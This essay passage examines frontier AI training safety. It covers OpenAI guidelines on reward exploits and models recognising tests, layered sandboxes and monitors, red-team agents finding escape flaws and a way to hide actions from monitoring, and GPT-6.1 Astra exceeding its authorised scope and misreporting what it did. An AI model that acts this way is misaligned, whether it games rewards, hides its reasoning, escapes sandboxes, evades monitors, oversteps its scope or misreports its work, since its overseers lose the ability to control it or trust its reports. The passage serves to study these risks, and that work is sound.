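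Many of its guidelines address problems that arose in the summer. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* reports that developers should clean their training tasks so that exploits don't earn rewards and penalise models that try them. They should measure how often models recognise tests and set levels at which a run must stop. Automated graders should not see a model's reasoning, because a model rewarded for how its reasoning looks may learn to leave its intentions out of that reasoning. Developers should also store transcripts where nobody can alter them.

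According to IT之家's *OpenAI 提出前沿 AI 训练安全指导原则*, the guidelines also call for several senior managers to review each safety case, each with the power to veto the run. Those responsible for the run should answer for the safety case in their performance reviews. If nobody responds to an urgent alarm within a set time, the run should pause automatically, which might have shortened the two and a half hours in September.

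The guidelines apply during training, so they partly answer the complaint about arguments that begin at release. But they cover only reinforcement learning, and Feakins and colleagues also object to separate safety cases for separate stages, because each stage affects the others. For example, an agent may develop a habit of probing its environment during training and do the most harm with it once deployed.

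OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (18 November 2026) describes how the company combines its safeguards. The company writes that it cannot yet fully rely on alignment to prevent harm during research, so it depends heavily on sandboxes and trains frontier models without live internet access. It also learned from the July attack not to rely on sandboxes alone, and it now monitors all internal use of models with tools. If one layer of protection fails, another should limit the damage.

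The layers add more protection when their failures are independent. Suppose there are three, and each misses one dangerous action in 100. If their failures are independent, all three miss a dangerous action one time in a million, but if the same actions get past every layer, the rate stays at one in 100. Independence is a reasonable guess for accidents, but an agent that searches for a way through will tend to find the actions that every layer misses.

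Tests of the layers have found gaps. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that OpenAI had teams of agents try to break out of its rebuilt systems. The agents found previously unknown flaws, including one in Brotli, a widely used data-compression program. OpenAI fixed the flaws and resumed training on 1 October. METR and Redwood Research reported on 22 October that a pilot review earlier in the year had found other weaknesses, one of which agents could have used to hide hundreds of actions from monitoring. OpenAI told the two organizations that it had repaired the weaknesses affecting its production safeguards, but they had not verified the repairs.

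Repairing a flaw that a search finds makes the system safer, but finding it also suggests that more may remain, and the search can't rule them out. The tank's designer knows that the pump adds at most 5 a step because she knows how the pump works. OpenAI's confidence in its sandbox, by contrast, rests largely on tests in which its own strongest agents failed to escape, and the next model may be better at escaping than they are.

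### GPT-6.1 Astra and authorised scope

OpenAI's decision not to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October 2026 shows what a developer can learn from tests without determining what a model pursues. The company tested whether the model stayed within the scope of its task, meaning the actions the user had authorised. *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026) reports that the model tended to go beyond this scope without asking for further instructions, and that in some tests it did not accurately disclose what it had done. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said that the model "didn't quite meet the bar". Mint also reports that the model sometimes relied on outside tools when that was unsafe.

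A tester can check scope much more easily than motive. The developer with the broken dates might authorise changes to one file. If her agent also edits a second file without asking, it has exceeded its scope, whether it did so to be thorough or to cover up a mistake. She can check for such an edit in the record of the agent's commands. She can also compare that record with the agent's own summary to find out whether she can trust its summaries.

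The model had improved in another respect, as it was less likely to stop before finishing a difficult task, which OpenAI calls laziness. According to Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch*, Jain said it remains difficult to balance keeping an agent within its scope against letting it push through obstacles. This is unsurprising, because stopping early and exceeding scope are both ways an agent can respond when the permitted route is blocked. A reward for finishing encourages the agent to continue, and training will not discourage unauthorised steps unless the score penalises them. OpenAI plans to investigate what caused the decline.

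The decision is good evidence that such tests can stop a release. One clear violation shows that a model doesn't always respect its limits, so a failed test supports a firmer conclusion than a passed one. If OpenAI retrains the model and it passes, that result will be open to the same doubts as any clean record, and training against the tests may also have taught the model to recognise them. In the remarks that Rai and Mint quote, Jain gave no failure rate or threshold, so outsiders can't tell from them how far the model fell short or what failure rate would be acceptable.

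OpenAI has since proposed requiring developers to show that their safeguards are adequate each time a model is about to pass a capability level set in advance. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) reports the proposal, which OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and its president, Greg Brockman, made in a post. At the first level, the criteria would focus on whether people can still monitor the model, because OpenAI has found that monitoring gets harder as capability grows.

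The company favours measuring capability with perplexity and other tests. Perplexity is the exponential of the average prediction loss per token, so a model that always gives the right token a probability of 0.5 has a perplexity of 2. Prediction loss is the one fully explicit objective in a language model's training, and it would thus help to decide when a developer has to produce a safety case. But OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, concedes that laboratories can't easily compare their perplexity values, and that perplexity misses the gains a model makes by reasoning step by step. Perplexity also doesn't show what an agent will do with its abilities. In the simulations by Huang and colleagues, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro had similar capability scores, yet Gemini 3 Pro was considerably more likely to carry out a harmful plan without the monitor noticing.
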